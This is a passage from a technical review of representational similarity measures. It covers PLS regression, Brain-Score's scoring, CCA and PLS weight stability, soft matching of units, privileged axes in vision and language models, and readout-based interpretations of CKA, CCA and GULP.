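2. Form the component c = Xw, a pattern over the stimuli.
3. Regress every unit of X on c and subtract the fitted part. Do the same for every unit of Y.
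4. Return to step 1 with what remains, until there are K components.
5. Predict Y by ordinary regression on the K components.

The variants of PLS differ in step 3. A symmetric version subtracts from Y its own weighted sum, Yv, instead of the part that c predicts. Helmer and colleagues note that all the variants agree on the first pair and differ only in the later ones. PLS correlation can find no more pairs than the smaller system has units, so it stops after one pair if Y is a single neuron, while PLS regression can continue until nothing remains of X.

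In the example, XᵀY is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so the first component is the object whether we predict Y from X or X from Y. The object accounts for 20% of the variance in Y and 90% of the variance in X, so one component explains 0.20 of Y from X but 0.90 of X from Y. The second component is the lighting, and the two components together explain all the variance in both directions.

The choice of direction is a compromise. Principal component regression, a simpler method, keeps the predictor's largest directions without looking at the target, and scikit-learn warns that it can discard small directions that matter for the prediction. At the other extreme, we could pick the single direction that explains most of the target, whatever its variance in the predictor. The scores with one direction are:

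| | Largest principal component | First PLS component | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X predicts Y | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Y predicts X | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Principal component regression mistakenly selects the lighting when Y is the predictor, because Y varies most along it, and PLS avoids this mistake. But when X is the predictor, both methods make the same choice and miss the lighting, which accounts for 80% of the variance in Y.

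### The number of components sets the invariance

If we rotate X to XQ, the weight vector in step 1 becomes Qᵀw, so the component is still XQQᵀw = Xw. The subtraction in step 3 leaves a rotated copy of the old remainder, so the later components don't change either. Rotating Y doesn't change the left singular vectors or the total error. PLS regression therefore ignores rotations of both X and Y, for any number of components, as long as we pool the variance of the target's units.

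Stretching the predictor can change the score. With one component, X predicts Z with a score of 0.50 and Y with a score of only 0.18, because the component corresponds to the object in X and to the lighting in Y. With two components, both scores are 0.68, the same as ordinary regression.

A target with a single unit shows where the sensitivity comes from. If its response pattern is y, then w is proportional to Xᵀy and the first component to XXᵀy. A linear readout produces the same pattern, up to scale, after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. One-component PLS regression is therefore equivalent to a single training step with the best possible step size, and it has the same bias towards large directions as gradient descent. Applying an invertible map A to X changes the pattern to XAAᵀXᵀy. The pattern stays the same, up to scale, for every X and y only if AAᵀ is a multiple of the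 identity, which means A is an orthogonal transformation combined with isotropic scaling.

Adding components gradually removes the dependence. The components are uncorrelated with each other, and each is a weighted sum of the units of X. Once there are as many components as X has independent units, they span every weighted sum of X's units, so step 5 becomes ordinary regression on X and has the same invariances.

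The number of components therefore controls the strength of regularisation, as κ does in ridge regression, and scikit-learn's documentation describes it this way too. A PLS score is hard to interpret without the number of components, because we don't know how much stretching the score ignores. As with unpenalised regression, using every component restores the full invariance only if there are fewer units than training stimuli.

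### What standardising the units does

All of this assumes that we only centre the columns. Much PLS work also standardises them, dividing each by its standard deviation. scikit-learn's *sklearn.cross_decomposition.PLSRegression* does this to both X and Y by default. Standardising is also usual in PLS correlation for neuroimaging. *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data* (2025) defines the method on standardised columns, and the study of seasonal affective disorder also standardised its scans and its design matrix.

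As in ridge regression, standardising removes differences in gain but also removes rotation invariance. If we standardise Y and predict Z from one component, the object comes first because it has the higher correlation with Z, and the score is 0.50. If we rotate Y by 45 degrees before standardising, the lighting comes first and the score is 0.18.

This tradeoff may be reasonable for brain–behaviour studies, where the columns of Y are often questionnaire scores with incompatible units and the result shouldn't depend on whether a scale runs to 10 or to 100. It is harder to defend when the columns are arbitrary coordinates.

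Standardising has nearly the opposite effect after a principal component analysis, where it enlarges the invariance class instead of shrinking it. Giving all the principal components equal variance whitens X, and since PLS regression ignores rotations, it then ignores every invertible linear map of the predictor, however few PLS components it uses. This requires that we keep all the principal components and compute them on the same stimuli.

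### How Brain-Score uses PLS

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, give a practical reason for choosing PLS regression. Ordinary regression was slow with so many units and not robust enough, so they followed earlier work from 2014 and used PLS with 25 components. Their data for areas V4 and IT came from two macaques, which saw 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, each about 50 times. The procedure for one layer of a network and one brain area, which Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, also describe, is roughly this:

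1. Reduce the layer to 1,000 principal components, computed from its responses to 1,000 separate photographs.
2. Divide the experimental images into ten parts. Fit PLS regression with 25 components on nine of them, predict the neural responses to the tenth, and repeat for each part.
3. Correlate the predicted and recorded responses of each neuron.
4. Estimate each neuron's noise ceiling by splitting the repeated presentations into halves and correlating the two.
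5. Correct the correlations for the ceiling, square them and take the median over neurons.

The projection in step 1 loses only directions along which the responses to those photographs don't differ, because a thousand centred responses span at most 999 directions. The 25 components in step 2 are a much tighter limit.

Papers differ in how they carry out step 5. Parthasarathy and colleagues correct each neuron's squared correlation before taking the median. Canatar and colleagues divide the median correlation by the median ceiling, which can give a different result when some neurons are much noisier than others. In an example for IT from Brain-Score's code repository, a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 give a score of (0.225/0.816)² = 0.076.

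The procedure ignores rotations and isotropic scaling of the network's activations, as long as it doesn't standardise the units. It ignores fewer transformations of the neural responses than either PLS or the correlations do alone. As with any score computed neuron by neuron, rotating the neural responses can change the result. The correlations ignore each neuron's gain, but PLS does not if one model covers all the neurons, because neurons with large responses have more influence on the choice of components. Suppose we predict Z from X with one component. The squared correlations for the two units are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.50. If we multiply the second unit of Z by 10, the lighting becomes the first component, the squared correlations become 0 and 0.36, and the mean falls to 0.18. Standardising Y would prevent this and has little downside here, since the score depends on the neurons'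 axes anyway.

Practice has since become more mixed. The example in a July 2024 copy of the repository still used a PLS benchmark. BERG's *brainscore vision*, which documents a tool that simulates neural recordings from Brain-Score's vision models, also describes a PLS fit. But *Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale in Rodent Visual Cortex* (2021) had already replaced principal components with random projection and PLS with ridge regression. A Stanford lecture on a newer benchmark, BBScore, lists PLS as one of 21 metrics. Brain-Score's language benchmarks used ordinary linear regression rather than PLS. In February 2026, a contributor named BKHMSI (2026) proposed changing them to ridge regression, and a maintainer agreed to use ridge from then on while keeping the old versions for reference.

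### Do PLS and ridge rank networks alike?

Canatar and colleagues compared PLS and ridge regression on the same network stages and brain areas, and the two methods generally ordered networks the same way. Their squared correlations also agreed strongly in all four visual areas, even though the training setups differed. For PLS, the researchers followed Brain-Score, using 25 components and training on 90% of the stimuli. For ridge, they trained on 60% of the stimuli and set the penalty to 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to none.

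It makes sense that PLS and regression agree, because regression with very many units also fits the predictor's large directions first, even without a penalty. In the running example, ridge regression with κ = 1 predicts Z with a score of 0.63 from X and 0.55 from Y. One-component PLS gives scores of 0.50 and 0.18, so both methods rank X above Y, but the gap is wider with PLS.

But the networks' stages ranged from early to late, and their scores varied widely. Agreement over such a range doesn't guarantee the same order among the few best models, whose scores are close. On Brain-Score's data for area V2, for instance, the model of Parthasarathy and colleagues scored 0.417 and the closest other model 0.402, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.007 over the ten parts of the data. Changing the regression method could plausibly reverse a difference that small.

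### Stable weights that are wrong

Brain-Score needs only the predictions. Some researchers interpret the weights to learn which units or brain regions carry a shared signal, so they need to know whether a new sample would give the same weights.

Helmer and colleagues studied this with artificial data. They drew X and Y from a normal distribution whose variances declined from one principal component to the next, and built in a single pair of related directions with a correlation they chose. They ran CCA and PLS correlation on samples of different sizes. The rows represent people rather than stimuli, and the columns represent brain and behavioural measurements.

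In small samples, CCA and PLS both overestimated the strength of the relation, and cross-validation underestimated it by a similar amount. For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per column, counting the columns of both matrices, to detect the relation with 90% probability and keep all errors below 10%. Typical studies had about five per column. In an example with 100 columns in each matrix, PLS needed even more samples than CCA to find the right weights.

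CCA's weights varied almost at random from one small sample to the next. PLS weights were often fairly consistent between samples but wrong in all of them, because they were biased towards the first principal component.

This bias follows from the covariance formula. In a sample of n rows, two unrelated directions have a chance correlation of about 1/√n. PLS multiplies this correlation by the spread along both directions, so if each system has singular values 3 and 1, the chance covariance between the two large directions is typically nine times that between the two small ones. The largest singular value of a noisy cross-covariance matrix therefore tends to belong to the large directions, whether or not they are related. CCA whitens the data, which gives all directions the same chance covariance, so its errors don't favor any particular direction.

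Helmer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, after reducing the brain and behavioural measurements to 100 principal components each. With about 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project, CCA's weights were unstable and PLS's were moderately stable. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, both were stable. The PLS weights resembled the first principal component in all the datasets. In 100 published CCA results, the number of samples per column alone predicted 83% of the variance in the reported correlations, which suggests that many of those correlations come mainly from overfitting.

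Another comparison of brain connectivity and behaviour, *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* (2023), reports that PLS weights had a correlation of about 0.80 with the first principal component of behaviour, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for CCA weights. The correlation PLS found also fell from 0.15–0.20 to 0.05 or less in new data.

A large sample doesn't guarantee stable results. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* (2024) used CCA and PLS to relate cortical thickness to two sets of scores in more than 9,000 children. For cognitive tests, the two methods found similar and reproducible relations. For a checklist of behavioural problems, the relation was statistically significant but not consistently stable across the two methods.

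Comparisons of networks rarely use close to 50 stimuli per column. With 1,000 principal components and 168 recording sites, that would require more than 58,000 images, although fewer would be enough if the correlation were stronger than 0.3. Anyone interpreting PLS weights should at least check how closely they match the first principal component, because weights from two samples can agree and still share a bias.

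## Should a measure ignore rotations at all?

In system X of the four-photograph example, one unit responds only to the object and the other only to the lighting. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, the units respond with (3u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₂ − 3u₁)/√2, so each responds to both the object and the lighting. CCA, Procrustes and CKA all give X and its rotated copy a perfect score. Regression and PLS ignore the rotation too, unless X is the target and we score its units separately.

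Ignoring rotations discards useful information if the individual units matter. In X, silencing the second unit removes the lighting signal, and a later neuron that connects only to the first unit still receives the object signal. In the rotated copy, silencing either unit leaves a mixture of both signals.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example from AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges. After a random rotation, the filters show hardly any trace of edge detection, yet CCA, Procrustes and CKA treat the original and rotated filters' responses (taken before the nonlinearity) as equivalent.

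### Matching units one to one

The permutation distance is defined like Procrustes distance, except that we may only reorder the units of Y. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P. Let xᵢ be the response pattern of unit i in X, and y_π(i) that of its partner in Y. Then

‖X − YP‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σᵢ xᵢᵀy_π(i).

The inner products xᵢᵀyⱼ are the entries of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY. We therefore need to choose one entry from each row and each column to maximize their sum. Williams and colleagues do this with a standard algorithm for assignment problems, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of units. Dividing the largest sum by ‖X‖‖Y‖ gives a permutation cosine. It can't exceed the Procrustes cosine, because every permutation is also an orthogonal transformation.

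For X and Y, the cross-covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 2. The best matching pairs the object units with each other and the lighting units with each other, which gives a cosine of 5/√50, or 0.71. If we rotate Y by 45 degrees, its units become (u₁ + 2u₂)/√2 and (2u₂ − u₁)/√2. The matrix then has rows (2.12, −2.12) and (1.41, 1.41), so the best matching sums to 3.54 and the cosine falls to 0.50.

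Khosla and Williams also define a correlation score, for which we scale every unit to length 1 before matching and then average the correlations of the matched pairs. The scores for the example are:

| | X and Y | X and rotated Y | X and rotated X |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean canonical correlation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
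| Permutation cosine | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Mean correlation of matched units | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The correlation score ignores permutations and positive rescalings of single units, which are exactly the symmetries of a hidden ReLU layer. None of the five main measures ignores exactly this set of transformations. Unlike CKA, the correlation score would be perfect for Armenta's rescaled copies of image classifiers, and it would still change if a representation were rotated.

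### Soft matching for unequal populations

One-to-one matching requires equal numbers of units. We could add silent units to the smaller system, but then some real units would have only silent partners. Khosla and Williams instead let a unit divide its match among several partners. If X has p_X units and Y has p_Y, the soft matching distance is given by

d² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where the entries of P can't be negative, each row sums to 1/p_X and each column to 1/p_Y. This is a transport problem. Each unit of X supplies 1/p_X of a total stock, each unit of Y needs 1/p_Y, and the cost of moving stock between two units is the squared distance between their response patterns. When the systems have equal numbers of units, splitting the supply never lowers the cost, so the result is the permutation distance divided by √p. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

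Soft matching depends on the proportion of units that carry each signal, as well as on which signals are present. Duplicating every unit of a system leaves it at distance zero from the original, but duplicating only some units does not. Suppose one system has an object unit and a lighting unit, and another has one object unit and two lighting units, all of length 1. A third of the total weight can go from object to object and half from lighting to lighting, but the remaining sixth has to go from object to lighting, so the correlation score is 5/6.

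A simpler method, semi-matching, pairs each unit with its most similar partner and allows several units to share one. This means a wide enough network can appear similar to any other network. Khosla and Williams give an example with two uncorrelated networks of three units each and a third network that contains the units of both. Semi-matching scores the first two at 0 against each other but at 1 against the third. Soft matching scores each of them at 0.5 against the third.

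### Testing whether the axes are arbitrary

If training left each network with randomly rotated axes, matching units between networks would mostly reflect chance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when something encourages features to align with the axes of the units. To test for a privileged basis, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one of two networks from its original axes to random ones and recomputed the soft matching score at each step. Similarity fell steadily in both early and late layers. This happened for networks with different random initial weights, for different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A measure that ignores rotations would have given the same score at every step.

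In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the question to several kinds of neural data. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas than other axes would.

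The tuning of some brain regions is very consistent across people. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) compared how regions selective for faces, bodies and places responded to 515 photographs in eight people. After correction for noise, the median correlations between people were 0.98 for the face region, 0.99 for the body region and 1.01 for the place region (the correction can push values slightly above 1). But each response was an average over all the voxels, or small volumes of tissue, in a region chosen for its selectivity, so the correlations don't show that single neurons match. The paper also concludes that selective units in artificial networks differ from the human regions, which limits how far brains and networks can share axes.

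### Language models

Transformers are a harder test, because we can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined the stream in 12 language models from six families. Using part of a set of 627 sentences, they matched each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in another, then computed each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences. They repeated this after applying a random rotation to one model's stream.

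The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but it was positive for all 12 pairs of models. Network width can't explain the difference, even though semi-matching gives wide networks higher scores, because rotation doesn't change the number of units. The score after rotation is probably high because a few large directions dominate many representations, so even random mixtures of them correlate.

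The same pattern appeared in brain scans of people reading the sentences. Rotation lowered the mean correlation between voxels and their best-matching units from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Single units also matched properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, better than random directions did.

But when de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the highest matching score on new data in each comparison, it always scored higher than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes partially canonical. They note that Khosla and colleagues had found the original axes in vision networks and sensory cortex to be much closer to the best rotation.

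### Where preferred axes come from

In hidden layers, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes privileged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that if two networks solve a hard task with minimal solutions and an affine map relates their representations, their privileged axes must also align. The earlier calculation for hidden ReLU layers gives a simple result of the same kind.

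In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether preferred axes improve performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while raising or lowering their soft matching similarity to a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, soft matching similarity also depends on geometry. Lowering it may have moved the networks away from a useful arrangement of stimuli as well as from useful axes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a rotation.

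The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its preferred axes need another explanation. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models at five sizes from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training. Before training, rotation lowered the matching score by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. After 143,000 steps, the drop was 0.014. They suggest that the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the choice of axes, may be responsible. Robinson (2025) likewise reports that whether specialised, brain-aligned units emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on the architecture.

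Rotating a trained model's residual stream doesn't change what the model computes, but the stream's axes can still carry information about what separate training runs share.

### Half the units at a time

Axes also matter to anyone who analyses only some of the units. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measures how much the result depends on which units are chosen. Raju splits the units at random into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of stimuli using each half separately, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits.

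In one demonstration, Raju rotated a representation onto its own principal components. The stability score fell from 0.903 to near zero, while CKA between the two versions stayed at 1.000. The score fell because principal components are uncorrelated and two halves of them contain different patterns.

X shows the same effect in reverse. It has one unit for the object and one for the lighting, so its only split separates the two signals, and the two tables of distances have a correlation of −0.5. After a 45-degree rotation mixes the signals, the object dominates both units, the tables are identical and the score rises to 1. A high stability score thus means that the units are redundant, not that each has a clear meaning.

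### Signals spread over many units

Strict matching can give a low score even when two systems carry the same signals. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 units and carry the same 1,000 uncorrelated signals with equal variance, but the axes of one are randomly rotated. Their Procrustes score is perfect, yet the correlations between single units are typically around 0.03, and the best matching raises the average only to about 0.1. A low matching score can therefore mean that the signals differ or that the same signals are mixed differently, and comparing it with the Procrustes cosine helps to tell which.

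Such mixtures are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that features often fail to align with single units even in a privileged basis. Networks can represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. No one-to-one matching can then give every feature its own unit. De Varda and colleagues found that one rotation fitted jointly to 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as separate rotations for each task, so much of the structure they were looking for lay along consistent directions other than the units' axes.

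Brain recordings add a sampling problem. If two animals had identical populations of a million neurons and we recorded 100 at random from each, the two samples would share an average of 0.01 neurons. Matching neurons between the samples could succeed only if many neurons had nearly the same tuning. Sampling is less of a problem for a measure based on inner products between stimuli, because each inner product is a sum over neurons, which a random sample can estimate.

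One possible remedy is to extract features first and match those instead of units. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, tried a version of this on brain scans of four people and several image networks:

1. Approximate the responses by 20 components, each with non-negative responses to the images and non-negative weights on the voxels or units. The method favours sparse components, and its results vary between runs, so they repeated it 50 times.
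2. For every pair of images, record how often the same component responds most strongly to both.
3. Correlate the resulting tables for the brain and the network.

They compared networks with three pathways of human visual cortex: the ventral stream, which is important for recognising objects; the dorsal stream, which guides action; and the lateral stream, which processes movement and social information. The networks scored as highly similar to all three under both linear regression and RSA. When compared using sparse components, they clearly resembled the ventral stream and were much less similar to the other two.

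Extracting components changed the result, but it may not have been necessary. Khosla and Williams had already found a preference for the ventral stream by soft matching voxels directly to the units of four image classifiers, while linear regression barely distinguished the pathways. Sensitivity to axes may explain both findings. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also compared brain regions and 35 image models, and found that soft matching and RSA both separated regions better than linear regression did. RSA ignores rotations, so some of the advantage over regression must come from sensitivity to stretching.

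The method of Marvi and colleagues also doesn't solve the problem of rotated copies. Its non-negative weights tie the components to the original axes, and in their simulations even small rotations lowered the score. Sparse coding without that restriction describes each response as a sum of a few learned directions. If we rotate the data, the best directions rotate with them and the strengths of the features stay the same. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) proposes sparse coding for separating features in superposition. Matching such features one to one would ignore rotations of the units but still require the two systems to share individual features, provided the sparse coding found the same features in both.

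## What does a similarity score say about what can be read out?

A neuron in the next brain area, or a unit in the next layer, usually receives input from many units and responds to a weighted sum of their activity. It can read out a signal that has no unit of its own, as long as some weighted sum comes close to the right pattern over the stimuli. Recovering a target pattern this way is called linear decoding. The target t lists one desired value per stimulus. For example, u₁ is the target for telling dogs from cars.

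We can also compare two systems by how similar their best readouts of the same target are. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA both measure this similarity, averaged over many targets. They differ in the penalty applied to the readout.

### The price of a readout

Suppose a readout has weights w on the units of X, so its output is Xw. We choose w to maximise

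tᵀXw − ½(a‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖²).

The first term is large when the output matches the target. The other terms penalize large outputs and large weights, with coefficients a and b respectively. Harvey and colleagues compare the penalty on outputs to the energy a neuron uses to fire, and the penalty on weights to the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses. Noise is another reason to penalize large weights, because independent noise of variance σ² in every unit adds σ²‖w‖² to the variance of the output.

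The best weights are w = (aXᵀX + bI)⁻¹Xᵀt. The output is K_X t, with K_X = X(aXᵀX + bI)⁻¹Xᵀ. The readout multiplies the target's component along each pattern (left singular vector) of X by λ/(aλ + b), where λ is the sum of squares along that pattern. We call this factor the readout strength.

Reading the same target from Y gives K_Y t, and the inner product of the two outputs is tᵀK_XK_Y t. If the target is random, with uncorrelated values of variance 1 at the different stimuli, the average inner product is tr(K_XK_Y).

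If only large weights cost anything (a = 0, b = 1), the readout strengths are simply the sums of squares, 9 and 1 for X and 1 and 4 for Y. Let t₁ and t₂ be the target's components along u₁ and u₂. The outputs are

9t₁u₁ + t₂u₂ from X, and t₁u₁ + 4t₂u₂ from Y.

Their inner product is 9t₁² + 4t₂². Since t₁² and t₂² both average 1, its mean is 9 + 4 = 13, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalising by each system's average agreement with itself gives the CKA of 0.35. Changing b rescales every output, but this scale factor cancels in the ratio.

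A CKA of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that either system lacks a signal. If the target is the object alone, the outputs are 9u₁ and u₁, which correlate perfectly. The outputs also correlate perfectly if the target is the lighting alone. The correlation drops when the target combines the two signals. For t = u₁ + u₂, it is 0.35, because the output from X mostly reflects the object and the output from Y mostly reflects the lighting.

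Like one-component PLS regression, these readouts also correspond to a single step of gradient descent, not to the best possible approximations to the target. We can therefore understand CKA as the agreement between two readouts after one step of training.

If the penalty applies only to large outputs (a = 1, b = 0), every readout strength is 1. The readout is then ordinary least squares, and X and Y give identical outputs for every target. The normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation, which is 1 for X and Y.

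Ridge regression uses both penalties, with a = 1 and b = κ, so the readout strengths are λ/(λ + κ). The usual comparison for ridge regression is the average squared difference between the outputs, ‖K_X − K_Y‖², whose square root is the GULP distance. With κ = 1, the squared distance between X and Y is (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.25.

| What costs something | Readout strengths in X | Readout strengths in Y | Result for X and Y |
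|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights | 9, 1 | 1, 4 | CKA = 0.35 |
| Large outputs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Mean squared canonical correlation = 1 |
| Both, with κ = 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | GULP distance = 0.5 |

The invariances of each measure follow from how it penalizes readout weights. As with the ridge penalty, stretching a representation unequally matters because it changes the size of the weights a readout needs, while rotating it doesn't. Choosing CCA therefore amounts to assuming that large weights carry no penalty, and choosing CKA to assuming that they carry a heavy one.

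### GULP and the meaning of the penalty

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced the GULP distance to measure how differently two representations would perform in later prediction tasks. They first scale each representation to a total variance of 1, which makes the distance invariant to isotropic scaling. For any κ above zero, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection relates the two scaled representations. At κ = 0, it reduces to a distance based on CCA. As κ grows, the readout strengths become proportional to the variances, so GULP approaches an unnormalised form of CKA. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study that form as a distance.

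Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest difference between the two systems' predictions for any target of limited size. Their formula gives only an upper limit on this difference, because it adds the squared differences along all directions. The error comes from swapping the order of a maximum and an average in the proof. In the example, the largest difference for a target of length 1 is 0.4, when the target is the object, but the formula gives 0.5. The formula is exact if GULP is described as an average over random targets.

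Kornblith and colleagues had considered a similar penalty for CCA but advised against it, partly because its meaning was unclear. In GULP, the penalty has a definite meaning, which is how strongly large weights are discouraged, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider it an advantage that the penalty can be varied. Among fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, GULP with a penalty of 10⁻⁶ mostly sorted them by the rank of their activation matrices, while a penalty of 10⁻² grouped them by depth.

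They also tested whether the GULP distance predicts how actual readouts behave. They took 37 pretrained image classifiers, gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression from each network to these labels, and compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. For each penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs of networks more accurately than CKA, CCA or projection-weighted CCA. This mostly confirms the mathematics, since random labels are the kind of target the formula assumes. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers, GULP no longer predicted the differences.

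### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance isn't an average over readouts, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it limits how far readouts can differ. Take the case where only large weights cost anything, and scale X and Y so that each has a total sum of squares of 1. Let P be their Procrustes distance and D² = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖² the average squared difference between their readouts. Let R be the participation ratio of the difference XXᵀ − YYᵀ, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Then

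P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

The right-hand inequality implies that if the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be similar. The left-hand inequality, rearranged as P² ≤ √R · D, implies the converse only if R is small. When the difference between the systems spreads over many directions, the readouts can agree closely on average even though the Procrustes distance is large.

For X and Y, the eigenvalues of the difference are 0.7 and −0.7, so R = 2, the smallest possible value for two systems scaled this way. D² is 0.98, and the inequalities allow values between 0.17 and 1.00.

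The converse fails for the earlier pair with a CKA of 0.99 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.5, in which each system spreads half its variance over 100 directions of its own. The difference has 200 eigenvalues of 0.005, so R = 200 and D² = 0.005, about 2% of the average squared output of either readout. Yet the Procrustes distance P is 1, out of a maximum of 1.41. This D² is the smallest possible for this P and R, because it equals the lower bound P⁴/R.

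This explains why Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but not the reverse. The inequalities also hold for other penalties on the weights if we first replace X with X(aXᵀX + bI)^(−1/2) and do the same to Y. The constants change when the total sums of squares differ from 1. With no penalty on the weights, this replacement is the whitening that turns Procrustes into CCA.

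### Which targets count

All these results assume that the target values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so knowing the target value for the dog by day doesn't help predict the value for the dog by night. Few real tasks are like this. If the task is about the kind of object, for example, the dog has the same target value by day and by night.

If the targets are correlated, the average agreement becomes tr(K_X K_t K_Y), where K_t = E[ttᵀ] describes which stimuli tend to have similar target values. If we keep the penalty on weights but give targets about the lighting a quarter of the variance of targets about the object, the normalised agreement between X and Y rises from 0.35 to 0.50. If all targets concern the object, it rises to 1. The agreement is invariant to rotation for any choice of targets, because K_t acts on the stimuli and a rotation acts on the units.

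Harvey and colleagues outline a version for large sets of stimuli in which the targets vary smoothly, so that similar images have similar values, but leave studying it to future work. They also define the best and worst cases over all targets of length 1. If the penalty applies only to the weights, the best target for X and Y is the object, which gives an agreement of 9, and the worst is any pattern that neither system contains, such as u₃, which gives an agreement of 0.

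Another option is to choose the targets by hand. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, did this for recordings from visual areas V4 and IT of two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. Their method works on two categories at a time:

1. Reduce each system to 25 principal components.
2. In each system, find the direction that best separates the two categories.
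3. Project every image onto that direction, which gives a graded value for how strongly the system favours one category over the other.
4. Within each category, correlate these values between the two systems, and correct for noise.

Because step 4 works within categories, two systems get a high score only if the same images are easy or hard for both; classifying the images correctly is not enough. The average correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with the monkeys. Stretching the 25 components doesn't affect how well step 2 can separate the categories, but stretching the representation before step 1 can change which components are chosen, as in SVCCA.

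### One function, many geometries

Average agreement over all targets differs from agreement on what a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the difference exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Without a nonlinearity, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry input signals that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them. The hidden representations can therefore have almost any geometry. In one network that solved its task perfectly, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden representations of the stimuli in the shape of an elephant.

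They then let networks drift at random among perfect solutions and compared the hidden layers. The RSA score between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. Linear regression scores depended mainly on how many irrelevant signals the predictor carried. These scores were sometimes high between networks with different functions, because a hidden layer that retains most of its input can predict almost anything.

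The freedom disappears if the weights are noisy. Noise in W₂ adds more error when the hidden activity is large, and noise in W₁ adds more when W₂ is large. Up to constants, the added error is the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared output weights. Enlarging the hidden activity along one direction allows smaller output weights there, and shrinking it requires larger ones, so one size is best for each direction. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the least error all have the same table of similarities between stimuli, so their hidden layers differ only by rotations and reflections. Neither noise in the input nor requiring good performance on new data removes the freedom.

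This result supports measures that ignore rotations but not stretching, provided training or evolution keeps weights small or makes them robust to noise. The proof covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. They could add useless units or rescale existing ones without changing the network's function, but accuracy then fell faster when they added noise to the weights.

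### Signals with little variance

Ordinary training can also give equally important signals very different variances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks reported both perfectly, even on new data. The sequel, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

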